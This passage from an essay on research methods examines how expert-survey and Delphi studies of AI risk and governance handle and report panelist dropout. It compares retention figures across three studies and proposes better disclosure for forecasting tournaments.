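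The study has hundreds of these ratings, so a few borderline ones may well have passed or failed because of which panelists remained. The paper's broad pattern, that developers and governments are responsible and the public is exposed, doesn't depend on those few.

The paper doesn't compare the leavers' ratings with the completers', so it is still unknown whether the two groups thought differently. The participant-flow chart in the supplement gives only head counts, but the individual ratings can answer the question if the public files link each person's answers across rounds. An analyst would count the third-round raters for each risk, recalculate the published averages with and without the 58 leavers, and compare the two groups' first-round ratings within each field of expertise. The team could add this analysis to the paper in a paragraph.

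### Smaller AI studies

In 2024 a two-round Delphi study asked experts about the future of European AI governance. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports 29 participants, but no question had 29 answers. Twenty-two people responded to the first round, 19 to the second, and only 12 to both.

Of the 22 first-round panelists, 12 (55%) returned for the second round and ten left. Seven newcomers brought the second round to 19 respondents, so dividing 19 by 22 would overstate retention at 86%. The paper's table gives the share returning as 63%, which is 12 of the 19 second-round respondents.

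The table also breaks down each round by type of expert. Both rounds had five policymakers and seven people from NGOs and think tanks. But with this much turnover, the membership of some groups may have changed considerably, and readers can't tell which ones.

Ojanen and colleagues let newcomers in because they wanted a wide range of views more than a consensus. They also asked mostly new questions in the second round instead of having people refine old answers. This limits the problem of dropout, because a new question has no earlier answers to compare, so a change in who responded can't be mistaken for people changing their minds. The researchers saw no systematic differences between returning and new respondents in the second round. That is reassuring about the newcomers, but checking whether the leavers were different would require comparing the first-round answers of the 10 who left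 with those of the 12 who returned.

The organizers could make that comparison because they tracked who had responded twice. They note that the survey was therefore not completely anonymous. Other organizers could link answers with less risk to anonymity by giving each panelist a random code and storing the codes apart from the names.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of a smaller group. The study held a two-hour online workshop on how far language models help criminals create malware. For each of five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest one the model could solve, then discussed and revised their estimates.

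The researchers invited 20 people and 11 accepted. Two of those couldn't attend, and two more left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but two had misread the questions, so the researchers excluded their answers.

The appendix lists individual estimates from seven people for the first two tasks and from five for the other three. These counts make sense if the two people whose answers stop are the two who left early, and the two who misread the question don't appear at all. If so, those who left early count only in the results for the first two tasks.

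The estimates are public, so anyone can check how much including the leavers changes the averages. The average final estimate for the first task was 27.7% with the leavers and 27.0% without them. For the second, it was 35.6% with them and 36.0% without. So the leavers had fairly ordinary views, at least until they left.

With five experts left, one person's availability could still move the overall average by several points. The experts worked in two separate groups, and each group had lost one person by the hardest task. The three remaining members of one group averaged 72% and the two remaining members of the other averaged 38%, for an overall average of 58%. If the group averages had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 51% if both leavers had come from the more worried group, and 65% if both had come from the other.

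Excluding people who misread a question is reasonable, but organizers decide whom to exclude after seeing the answers. They should publish the excluded estimates too, so readers can see how the exclusions changed the average.

The three studies compare as follows:

| | Saeri and colleagues | Ojanen and colleagues | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 826 through two of four channels | 203 | 20 |
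| Started | 272 | 22 | 9 |
| Finished | 214 | 12, plus 7 newcomers | 7, of whom 5 had usable answers |
| Cumulative retention | 79% | 55% | 78% |
| Reasons for leaving | None in the text | None in the methods section | Not stated for the two who left midway |
| Leavers' views compared with completers' | No | No, only newcomers' with returners' | Not in the text, but possible from the appendix |
| Leavers' answers in the final figures | Unclear | Yes, for first-round questions | Apparently, for the first two tasks |

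It also helps to describe the people who never answered, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) does for a small Delphi exercise in which 15 of 32 invited experts responded. Its appendix shows that both government experts responded, compared with four of eight from industry, four of ten from nonprofits and five of 12 from universities. The researchers also considered the nonrespondents' existing work when judging whether the sample was representative.

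Organizers could also do this for people who leave partway through. Many AI experts publish papers, give talks and argue online about the same questions that panels cover. Someone who doesn't know which panelists left could sort each expert's public statements into rough categories, such as "expects human-level AI within ten years." This evidence is crude and will miss people who changed their minds in private, but it doesn't depend on the questionnaire that the dropouts stopped answering.

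### Disclosure in the large forecasting exercises

The reporting from LEAP, the monthly panel, comes closest to the model table. The organizers publish turnout by panelist type and the professions of the experts who answered, but a grid showing how many people answered each pair of waves would also be useful.

Dropout in the 2022 persuasion tournament is harder to follow, because the Forecasting Research Institute's posts give different numbers of experts and the dropout rates come from a forum comment. Its readers also need a count of participants at each stage.

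Tournament reports should also include something an ordinary Delphi table lacks, which is how many of the forecasts in a final median came from people who had already quit, and how old those forecasts are. If 40 forecasts are from the last week and 40 are from four months earlier, the median combines views from two dates, and AI can change a lot between them.
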